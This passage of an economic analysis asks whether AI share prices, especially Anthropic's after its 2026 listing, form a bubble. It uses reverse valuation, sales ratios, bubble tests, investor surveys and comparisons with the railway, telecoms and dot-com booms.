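A reverse valuation starts from the market price and works out what future would justify it. For Anthropic, assume that shareholders want 10% a year for five years and receive no dividends. Assume also that in 2031 the company will be worth 25 times its yearly earnings and will keep 25% of its revenue as profit after tax:

1. Value in 2031: $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $2.82 trillion
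2. Yearly earnings: $2.82 trillion / 25 = $113 billion
3. Yearly revenue: $113 billion / 0.25 = $451 billion

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which would have to grow by about 46% a year to reach $451 billion. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone, but very few companies have sustained 46% annual growth from so large a base. The $451 billion target is about two and a half times the current revenue of Amazon's cloud business.

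The profit margin is at least as hard to achieve. With corporate tax at 21%, a net margin of 25% requires an operating margin of about 32%, more than twice Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter. If all earnings reach shareholders as cash and shareholders still require a 10% annual return, they will pay 25 times earnings only if they expect earnings to grow 6% a year forever after 2031.

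Changing the margin and the multiple gives a wide range of required revenue, shown here with the yearly growth needed to reach it:

| Value in 2031 | 15% net margin | 25% net margin | 35% net margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times earnings | $939 billion (69%) | $564 billion (53%) | $403 billion (43%) |
| 25 times earnings | $752 billion (62%) | $451 billion (46%) | $322 billion (36%) |
| 30 times earnings | $626 billion (56%) | $376 billion (41%) | $268 billion (32%) |

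The highest requirement is three and a half times the lowest, though none of these assumptions is absurd. The required revenue also depends on the number of shares. Starting from Bhuiyan's $1.3 trillion, the central case needs only $335 billion of revenue. If Anthropic instead issues 2% more shares each year to pay its staff, it needs $498 billion, because today's shareholders will own a smaller part of the company.

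Professional analysts disagree just as widely. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that a value of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. The central case above requires about the same revenue a year later, at almost twice the price. The difference is probably partly because PitchBook assumed gross margins of 40% to 50%, far below the roughly 85% that Anthropic's accounts later implied. With a gross margin below 35%, PitchBook calculated, Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. Morningstar, by contrast, valued the shares at $92 soon after their debut, only 5% below the first day's closing price.

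### Valuation ratios

The simplest test divides a company's price by its earnings or its sales and compares the result with other companies or other years. Anthropic has no useful ratio of price to earnings because it has reported a loss. These are the ratios of price to sales, with the latest quarter's sales multiplied by four (for Nvidia, the quarter that ended in April 2026):

| Company | Value in November 2026 | Annualised sales | Ratio |
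| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion | $326 billion | 11 |

The two developers are expensive by this measure, but they are growing much faster than most companies. If Anthropic's sales tripled and its share price stayed the same, its ratio would fall below 9. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI, which counts some sales made through partners more conservatively than Anthropic does.

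A change in a company's price-to-sales ratio can be more informative than its level. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, about 22 times its annualised sales for that quarter. By November 2026 its value had fallen by 28% while its sales had grown, and the ratio had halved. This could mean either that a bubble in Nvidia's shares has partly deflated or that investors now expect its growth to end sooner.

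The Bank of England wrote in December 2025 that share valuations across the American market were reminiscent of those before the dot-com crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The Bank called the valuations of AI-focused companies "particularly stretched". That is a reason for caution, but one earlier crash isn't enough to estimate the probability of another.

### Tests for explosive prices

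A rational bubble has to grow at least at the required return for as long as it lasts, so it eventually outgrows the company's dividends or sales. The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a widely used test for this pattern in 2015. In simplified form, it estimates the equation:

Change in y = α + β × previous y + random noise

Here y might be the ratio of price to dividends. If β is zero, the ratio's current level doesn't help predict its next change. If β is above zero, the ratio rises faster the higher it gets. With a β of 0.05 and α at zero, a ratio of 20 tends to rise by 1 in the next period and a ratio of 40 by 2.

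A single estimate over many years could miss a bubble that grew and then burst, because the rise and the fall would partly cancel out. The recursive test therefore repeats the estimate for many start and end dates, takes the strongest sign of explosive growth, and compares it with what chance would produce in a market without a bubble. Economists can also use the test to date the start of an explosive period. With an earlier version, they dated the start of the dot-com boom to 1995, almost five years before prices peaked, so an investor who sold at the first signal would have missed most of the rise.

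Wang and Chen recommend these tests for AI companies' shares but do not run them. Anthropic's shares had traded for only 11 days by 4 December, which is far too short a record. Even with a longer record, the tests could mislead, because a young company's sales can also grow explosively. Anthropic's revenue rose about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. If its price had followed its revenue, the test would have detected explosive growth without any bubble. Testing the ratio of price to sales reduces this problem, but the ratio can also rise for good reasons, such as better profit margins.

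Other researchers look for prices that rise faster than exponentially while swinging more and more often, a pattern they interpret as a sign that investors are copying one another. Wang and Chen warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers fit a curve to the prices and which dates they choose.

### Sharp rises and later crashes

Fama has argued that the word "bubble" is useful only if investors can predict the fall. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this in 2019 on American industries since 1926. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares more than doubled in two years and beat the market by more than 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by at least 40% within two years. Fama was partly right, though, because average returns after these rises were not unusually low.

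These findings are compatible because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. For example, if shares in half of the industries crash by 40% and shares in the other half gain 60%, the average return is still 10%. An investor who avoided every such industry would have missed the gains as well as the crashes.

Nvidia doesn't meet the condition of having doubled in two years, since it was worth about as much in November 2026 as in November 2024. But it is only one company in the industry, and other chip makers may have risen much more.

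Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when companies in the industry were issuing many new shares and prices were volatile. AI fits this description well. The three largest IPOs on record took place between June and November 2026, with Anthropic raising $81 billion, SpaceX about $75 billion and the memory chip maker SK Hynix $26.5 billion, according to ABC News. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not all of the money it raised is a bet on AI. Companies have good reason to sell shares when they think investors are overpaying, but a company that needs data centres would have to raise money even if its shares were fairly priced.

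### Rises and falls without irrational investors

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in 2009 that the shares of companies with a new technology can soar and then collapse even if every investor is rational. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology is. Few companies use it, so its failure would do little harm to the economy, and diversified investors require little extra return for the risk. Good news then pushes prices up. As the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, investors can no longer escape the risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return and prices fall.

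A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company will pay $1 in cash next year:

| Stage | Expected growth | Required return | Value of a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors know little about the technology | 2% | 10% | $12.50 |
| Early results are good | 5% | 10% | $20.00 |
| The whole economy depends on it | 5% | 14% | $11.10 |

The price rises by 60% and then falls by 44%, even though the technology turns out better than investors first expected. This looks like a bubble in hindsight, but investors couldn't have predicted the fall, because they didn't know in advance that the technology would be good enough for everyone to adopt it.

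AI may have entered something like the last stage. Stan reports that American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut because of worries about AI. An investor who owns the whole market therefore now carries much of AI's risk. Higher interest rates can have the same effect as this extra risk. If investors required 12% a year instead of 10%, Anthropic would be worth about $1.07 trillion rather than $1.75 trillion on the same forecast of revenue and profit. The multiple in 2031 would fall from 25 to about 17, because buyers then would also require 12%. A 39% fall in the share price would therefore not be evidence that anyone had been wrong about AI.

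### A bubble in some parts of the industry

In May 2026, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They look at each part of the industry separately:

| Part of the industry | Support for high prices | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Large sales and high margins | Investors treat a temporary shortage as permanent |
| Cloud computing | Established customers and strong finances | Companies build to keep up with rivals and earn little |
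| Data-centre projects | Scarce power and buildings | The debt outlasts the chips |
| Model developers | Rapid growth | Computing is costly and rivals' models are similar |
| Applications | Some products fit deeply into customers' work | Customers can easily switch |

They see the clearest signs of a bubble in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the valuations of the largest public infrastructure suppliers are better supported, because those companies already have large sales and profits.

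Separating the parts is sensible because a chip maker can be fairly priced while a start-up that resells access to a model is not. But Wang and Chen present no new estimates and run none of the tests they describe, so their conclusion is an informed judgement about other people's evidence. Their proposed research plan lists as a hypothesis to test the claim that evidence of a bubble is stronger in some parts than in others.

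It is also hard to call a bubble "localized" when parts of the AI industry buy from one another. If investors are overpaying for model developers, the developers can afford more computing than revenue from their customers would support, and some of the chip makers' profits depend on that excess. The chip makers would look well supported by profits until the developers' funding stopped. Wang and Chen recognise this danger in another of their untested hypotheses.

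Anthropic's prospectus has made its price easier to assess than it was in May, when the company was still private and its accounts were opaque. But its value still depends on revenue in the 2030s.

### What fund managers believe

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. In November 2026, 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, up from 23% in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). The 34% measures how many managers fear a bubble more than any other such risk, not how many think there is one. It can include managers who consider a bubble unlikely, and it may leave out some who are sure that AI shares are overpriced but worry more about war. AI also came first in a separate question about possible sources of market disruption, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk*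 (2026).

The change from October is also hard to interpret. The share of managers who chose a disorderly rise in bond yields fell to 13%, from between 31% and 33% in the previous two months. If each manager picks one risk, some of the increase for AI may come from those who stopped worrying about bonds.

The managers' holdings are better evidence of what they believe. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12%, the biggest drop since June 2006. More managers were still above their benchmark than below it, and managers kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash. One would expect these holdings if managers thought prices were fair but risky, or if they thought prices were too high and hoped to sell before everyone else.

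Only 16% of the managers wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020. Fifty-two percent expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, a forecast that readers can check by May 2027. A cut wouldn't prove there had been a bubble, since it would reduce Nvidia's sales but increase the free cash flow of the company making the cut.

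Opinion surveys can show whether investors are nervous, and whether so many of them hold the same shares that a rush to sell would move prices sharply. Fund managers can't predict the 2030s any better than anyone else, so their opinions don't establish what the shares are worth. A survey of why managers hold AI shares would be more useful. If most said that they expected to sell at a higher price, and would not hold the shares just for the cash they pay out, that would be direct evidence that one half of the definition of a bubble is met.

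### What central banks and the IMF say

Official bodies have warned about AI share prices for more than a year. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote that risky asset prices appeared "stretched". A year later, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) named a fall in AI-related prices as one of the IMF's three main concerns. According to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), the IMF's full report also acknowledged that the companies at the centre of the boom had stayed profitable, which eased the pressure on valuations.

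The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. It warns that the industry's financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one area is more likely to spread to others. Earlier that month, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI investment would threaten financial stability if markets had overvalued its returns or if the profits came late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Even if Anthropic reached its required value of $2.82 trillion, taking seven years instead of five would reduce its shareholders' annual return from 10% to 7%.

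Central banks mostly assess how much damage a fall in prices would do. This does not test for a bubble, because they would have reason to prepare for a fall even if current prices were fair. They also don't say when prices might fall, so it is hard to tell when a warning has proved wrong. However, they can see more of who has lent to whom than other commentators can.

The IMF's work on circular financing is the most directly relevant to fundamental value. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in 14 such deals since 2023, companies received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The forecasts that support suppliers' share prices include this promised revenue. But if a developer's share price collapses, it may be unable to raise the money to meet its commitments, and its suppliers will then receive less cash. A fall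 in share prices can therefore reduce fundamental value, even if the earlier prices were reasonable given the forecasts at the time.

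## Comparisons with railways, telecoms and the dot-com boom

Nobody yet knows whether the technology will earn enough revenue to justify today's AI share prices and data centres. For past technology booms, the later revenue is on record, so it is possible to check what customers were paying before each crash and whether that evidence would have warned an investor.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

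In 1845, Britain had 2,441 miles of railway, which earned £6.1 million a year. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and between 1844 and 1846 Parliament approved about 8,000 more miles. Investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

Railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen by 64% by October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares issued at £50 that rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Spending kept growing after prices began to fall because shareholders had promised to pay for their shares in instalments, and a half-built railway earned nothing. Rising capital spending is therefore weak evidence that a boom is sound.

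Railway investors had forecasts of demand from promoters, who hired "traffic takers" to count the coaches and wagons on a route and estimate what a railway could earn from that traffic. The method had worked well in the 1830s. At six railways that Odlyzko discusses, revenue in 1843 was 80% of the 1836 forecast, although construction had cost twice the estimate.

The railway plans of the 1840s required a large increase in traffic. Enthusiasts hoped to have up to £400 million invested by about 1850 and to earn 10% a year on it. If a third of revenue went on running costs, the railways would need £60 million of revenue a year, ten times the 1845 figure. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

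At least one writer warned investors in time. In October 1846, the science writer Dionysius Lardner calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to earn even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Investors ignored his warning, although the arithmetic was simple.

Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. For a railway with a planned cost of £1 million and an official profit forecast of 7%, these errors combine as follows:

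| | Planned | Actual, with revenue 35% lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost | £1,000,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £117,000 | £76,000 |
| Yearly running costs | £47,000 | £38,000 |
| Yearly profit | £70,000 | £38,000 |
| Return | 7% | 2.5% |

Government bonds paid about 3%, with much less risk.

Rising dividends at established railways were a poor guide to what new lines would earn. Dividends at 52 established railways rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, according to research cited in *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Some economists conclude from statistical tests that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices in these years, and that there was therefore no bubble. But those dividends came from lines that were already open, often on the best routes. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 as new lines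 opened.

Railway companies in Britain had built about 60% of the approved mileage by 1852, and by 1905 the industry's revenue was £109 million a year, well above what investors had hoped for in 1845. The enthusiasts were right about the technology but expected the revenue too soon. The delay matters because, at a required return of 5%, a pound of profit that arrives in 25 years is worth only about 30p today.

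### The false claim about internet traffic

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country because they expected internet traffic to double every three months. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* traces the claim to a 1997 press release from the telecoms company WorldCom. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but after that it doubled only once a year. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko published the slower rate in *The size and growth rate of the internet* in 1998, two years before the crash. The head of the network company Level 3 was still citing the three-month figure to financial analysts in late 2000.

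Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold each year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, calculates that this would have required each of 500 million users to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

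Companies also made the mistake of applying the internet's growth rate to all traffic. The internet used only a tenth of long-distance capacity at the end of 1997, and other traffic grew more slowly. The shares and growth rates below come from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. If they stayed constant, total demand would have grown about fourfold in four years:

| Use of long-distance networks | Size at end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 |
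| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Odlyzko's own estimate of demand growth is also about fourfold. Over the same period, potential capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as much fibre and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data. The extra fibre alone would have roughly matched demand, so most of the glut came from better equipment.

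By about the end of 2002, telecoms companies were using only about 10% of their fibres, and only about 10% of the available channels in those. These figures overstate the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so it makes sense to bury plenty of spare strands. A fairer measure is the share of fully equipped, ready-to-use internet capacity taken up by traffic, which an analyst quoted by Laser Focus World estimated at 5% to 15%.

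Total revenue from telecoms services was still rising after the crash, while equipment makers' sales collapsed, so revenue from telecoms customers would not have revealed this problem. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the crash to when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded demand. Comparing traffic with capacity would have given the useful warning, but few companies published both.

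### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion, according to Lazonick and March in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. MIT Technology Review's *How Lucent Lost It* (2005) says Lucent pursued hundreds of new phone companies that had little capital and no profits, and lent them the money to buy its products. Other equipment makers did the same. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Nortel lent $150 million to NETtel, which went bankrupt, and that the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

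As of September 2000, Lucent had agreed to lend customers up to $6.7 billion and to guarantee up to $1.4 billion of their other debts. It had lent $1.3 billion, roughly 4% of its yearly sales. Even if customers had repaid none of it, the loss would have been small compared with the $16 billion Lucent lost in its 2001 financial year. The larger danger was that these customers would stop buying when their funding ran out. By 2006, Lucent's revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion. Similarly, when AI companies finance one another, a supplier can stand to lose much more in sales than it has put into a customer.

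Lucent's accounts disclosed the loans, but readers drew different conclusions. In April 2000, Carley Cunniff of the cautious Sequoia Fund warned the fund's shareholders that the amount Lucent's customers owed it was rising fast. In January 2001, *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001) quoted the loan figures, said "things look okay here" and rated the shares a strong long-term buy. The shares had already fallen by 84%, to about $13. The report set a five-year target of $43, but less than two years later they were worth under a dollar.

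Lucent's revenue was also unreliable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged the company with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that involved booking sales too early. Any test based on revenue is therefore reliable only if the revenue is genuine.

### Dot-com companies

Many internet start-ups spent their investors' money on advertising with other internet companies. Yahoo, which ran one of the most popular websites, was profitable in 2000, and its revenue nearly doubled to $1.1 billion. But many of its advertisers were start-ups. When their funding ran out, Yahoo's revenue fell by 35% to $717 million in 2001, even though more people were using the internet. Investors could have seen this risk in a list of Yahoo's customers, but not in its growth. AI developers face the same risk because they also sell to start-ups.

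In *Burning Up*, published in Barron's on 20 March 2000, the journalist Jack Willoughby used company accounts to project that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would run out of cash within a year. The Nasdaq index had peaked ten days earlier and eventually fell by 78%.

Profitable companies were more likely to survive. The auction site eBay made a profit of $48 million in 2000, and its revenue grew by more than 70% the next year. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies, spent $11.8 million on advertising in a period when its sales were $619,000, and closed in November 2000. But investors who judged companies only by profit would have wrongly rejected Amazon, which lost $1.4 billion in 2000. Amazon had borrowed €690 million a few weeks before the crash, which gave it time to become profitable.

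Profits did not protect people who bought shares at the peak of the dot-com boom. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was profitable and worth about $550 billion in March 2000, around 30 times its yearly sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar ratios in November 2026. Cisco's sales roughly tripled, but its shares took until December 2025 to return to their 2000 peak.

### Two booms that paid off

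Investors in Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, eventually did well. They initially committed more than 8% of a year's GDP, and cost overruns roughly doubled the bill. Share prices crashed, and for years the market value of many railways was less than their owners had put in.

The London and South Western Railway was one of the more successful railways. In June 1835, an investor who had paid £10 towards a share could sell it for only £5.50. By the end of 1843, an investor who had paid every instalment and bought every new share on offer had put in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. A year later, dividends were 9.7% a year on the money invested. Yet in 1840, an observer comparing share prices with money spent could reasonably have called the whole railway boom a mistake.

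Cloud computing in the 2010s is a more recent success. Amazon spent billions of dollars on data centres before it first published separate results for its cloud business, AWS, in April 2015. AWS was already profitable, though until then outsiders could see much of the spending but not the return, and many suspected it was losing money. AWS's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $35 billion in 2019, when its operating profit was $9.2 billion.

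Amazon could add data centres in stages as customers arrived, whereas a half-built railway line is of little use. Amazon also had a large retail business and did not depend on new investors to finish its projects. Both advantages apply to much of today's AI spending, but they weaken as cloud companies borrow more and sign longer contracts.

### Which innovations produce bubbles

Histories of bubbles usually start with the crashes, so they can't show how often a new technology avoids one. The business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch tried to correct this in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), which examines 88 innovations over about 150 years, including many that produced no bubble. They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

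- Nobody knows which companies will make money from the technology, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it.
- Inexperienced investors enter the market.
- People can tell a simple, exciting story about the technology's future.

AI fits all four conditions. In a 2025 interview with Wired, Goldfarb gave it the maximum score of eight on the pair's scale. Anthropic's listing has since made it easier to buy shares in a company that does nothing but AI. Cloud infrastructure met the second condition poorly because its largest suppliers were parts of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This may help explain why it produced no comparable bubble. The framework estimates how well conditions suit a bubble, not whether a price is too high. Researchers who already know how a boom ended may also let that influence how they judge its "story".

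In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divides each major technological revolution since the 1770s into two periods, installation and deployment. During installation, investors pour money into new infrastructure and competing companies, and share prices stop reflecting profits. A crash usually follows. During deployment, established businesses learn to use the infrastructure, governments adapt their rules, and the benefits spread through the economy. Wang and Chen use her theory to explain how a useful technology can attract too much investment in its early years.

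AI's place in this scheme is unclear. If AI is a new revolution, the present boom looks like the installation period, and a crash would be normal. Perez argued in 2024 that AI is instead part of the computing revolution, which began in the 1970s and already had its crash in 2000. The theory gives no dates, and with only five revolutions to study, it is easy to fit to events after they happen. The railway boom of the 1830s is also an awkward case for the theory, because investors were earning good returns within a decade. Odlyzko complains that almost all standard works on technology and business cycles ignore or misdescribe that boom.

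### AI beside railways and telecoms

The table compares the peak of each earlier boom with AI in 2026. The telecoms investment figure is based on the roughly $120 billion that American network operators spent in 2000, according to their trade association. The AI figure is the Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion divided by American GDP of about $32 trillion.

| | British railways, 1847 | US telecoms, 2000 | AI, 2026 |
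| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in one year as a share of GDP | 7.3% | About 1.2% | About 2.4%, but some of this spending is outside the US |
| Yearly growth in infrastructure owners' revenue | 12% | Gap: rising, but no comparable figure | AWS 39%, Azure 48%, Google Cloud 103%, all including ordinary cloud services |
| Use of capacity | Gap: revenue per mile fell by 14% | 5–15% of equipped internet capacity (late 2002) | 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs. Gap: no industry figure |
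| Main source of finance | Individuals buying shares in instalments | Shares, bonds and suppliers' loans | Cloud companies' profits, with growing debt and share sales |
| Life of the assets | Many decades for tunnels and embankments | Decades for fibre, far less for equipment | About 3–6 years for chips, 20 for buildings and power |

The capacity figures are the least comparable. The telecoms estimate dates from after the crash, while AI has not had one. The telecoms estimate also measures how much data the networks carried, whereas Oracle's figure counts the chips customers are using, regardless of how heavily they use them.

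### Where the comparison favours AI

AI companies have much better evidence of demand than the telecoms companies had. Customers are using nearly all of Oracle's chips, and cloud revenue is growing several times as fast as railway revenue did in 1847.

The revenue that AI needs is also smaller relative to its market. Railway enthusiasts expected revenue of more than 10% of Britain's GDP, nearly all of it from people and businesses in Britain. Bain estimates that AI needs $2 trillion a year by 2030, which is about 6% of American GDP but less than 2% of world output, and AI companies sell worldwide. The growth required is still steep. The railways needed their revenue to reach ten times its 1845 level in about six years, but after seven years it had reached only two and a half times that level. Bain's figure is about 15 times the current annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined,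 though other companies will supply part of it.

One advantage of chips' short life is that a glut would end sooner. Suppose an industry has 50% more capacity than it needs, demand stays flat and everyone stops buying. If chips last five years and wear out evenly, the excess would be gone in 20 months. If fibre lasts 25 years, the same excess would take more than eight years to clear. So prices would recover faster after an AI crash, although the owners of the surplus chips would still have lost their money.

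### Where it counts against AI

High use of existing capacity is weak evidence of demand for capacity that hasn't opened yet. Britain's existing railways were doing well in 1845, and their dividends kept rising until 1847, but revenue per mile fell as new lines opened. Much of the computing capacity that AI companies are now paying for will open in 2027 or later. The parallel with the railways will hold if revenue per dollar of equipment also falls when that capacity opens.

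Better technology could also create a glut, even if companies don't build too many data centres. New equipment multiplied the capacity of each telecoms fibre, and better chips and more efficient models similarly let the same building produce more tokens. As Ramp's data showed, selling more tokens at lower prices doesn't always increase revenue. Counting only chips and buildings underestimates how fast supply is growing, just as counting fibre miles did in telecoms.

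AI investors also can't wait as long for demand as railway and telecoms investors could. A railway that opened 20 years too early still had its tunnels and embankments when the traffic came, and spare fibre could stay in the ground until someone needed it. A chip bought in 2026 will probably be worth little by 2032, whether or not anyone has used it. Only the buildings and power equipment, 40% of the cost in the earlier payback example, could serve later customers.

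Fibre networks went out of date too, so the contrast with telecoms is less sharp than it looks. Operators shut down the first transatlantic fibre cable because a single channel on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much as the entire old cable. Companies were selling undersea capacity on 25-year contracts. Odlyzko argued that, with traffic doubling every year, such a contract was really good for only about three years, which is no longer than the pessimists' estimate for the useful life of AI chips.

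### What a handful of cases can establish

The railways of the 1840s transformed the economy without rewarding the people who paid for them, yet the huge speculative railway boom of the 1830s did not end in losses. Neither a technology's economic importance nor the size of a speculative boom determines by itself whether investors profit. Fast-growing revenue can also depend on money from other companies' investors, as Yahoo's did.

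The five infrastructure booms mentioned here are too few to estimate the probability of an AI crash reliably. Two paid off, and three ended in a crash: the railways of the 1840s, telecoms, and the British railway boom described in *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). Even if these were a random sample of all such booms, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate would be about 15% to 95%. The sample is also biased towards crashes, because historians write more about them. Adding more cases would mean including technologies that are less like AI.

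Investors also learn from earlier booms, so past booms are not independent of one another. In the 1840s, railway investors remembered that shares had collapsed in the 1830s and then recovered, and that the sceptics had been wrong. Many therefore kept their shares as prices fell after 1845, expecting another recovery.
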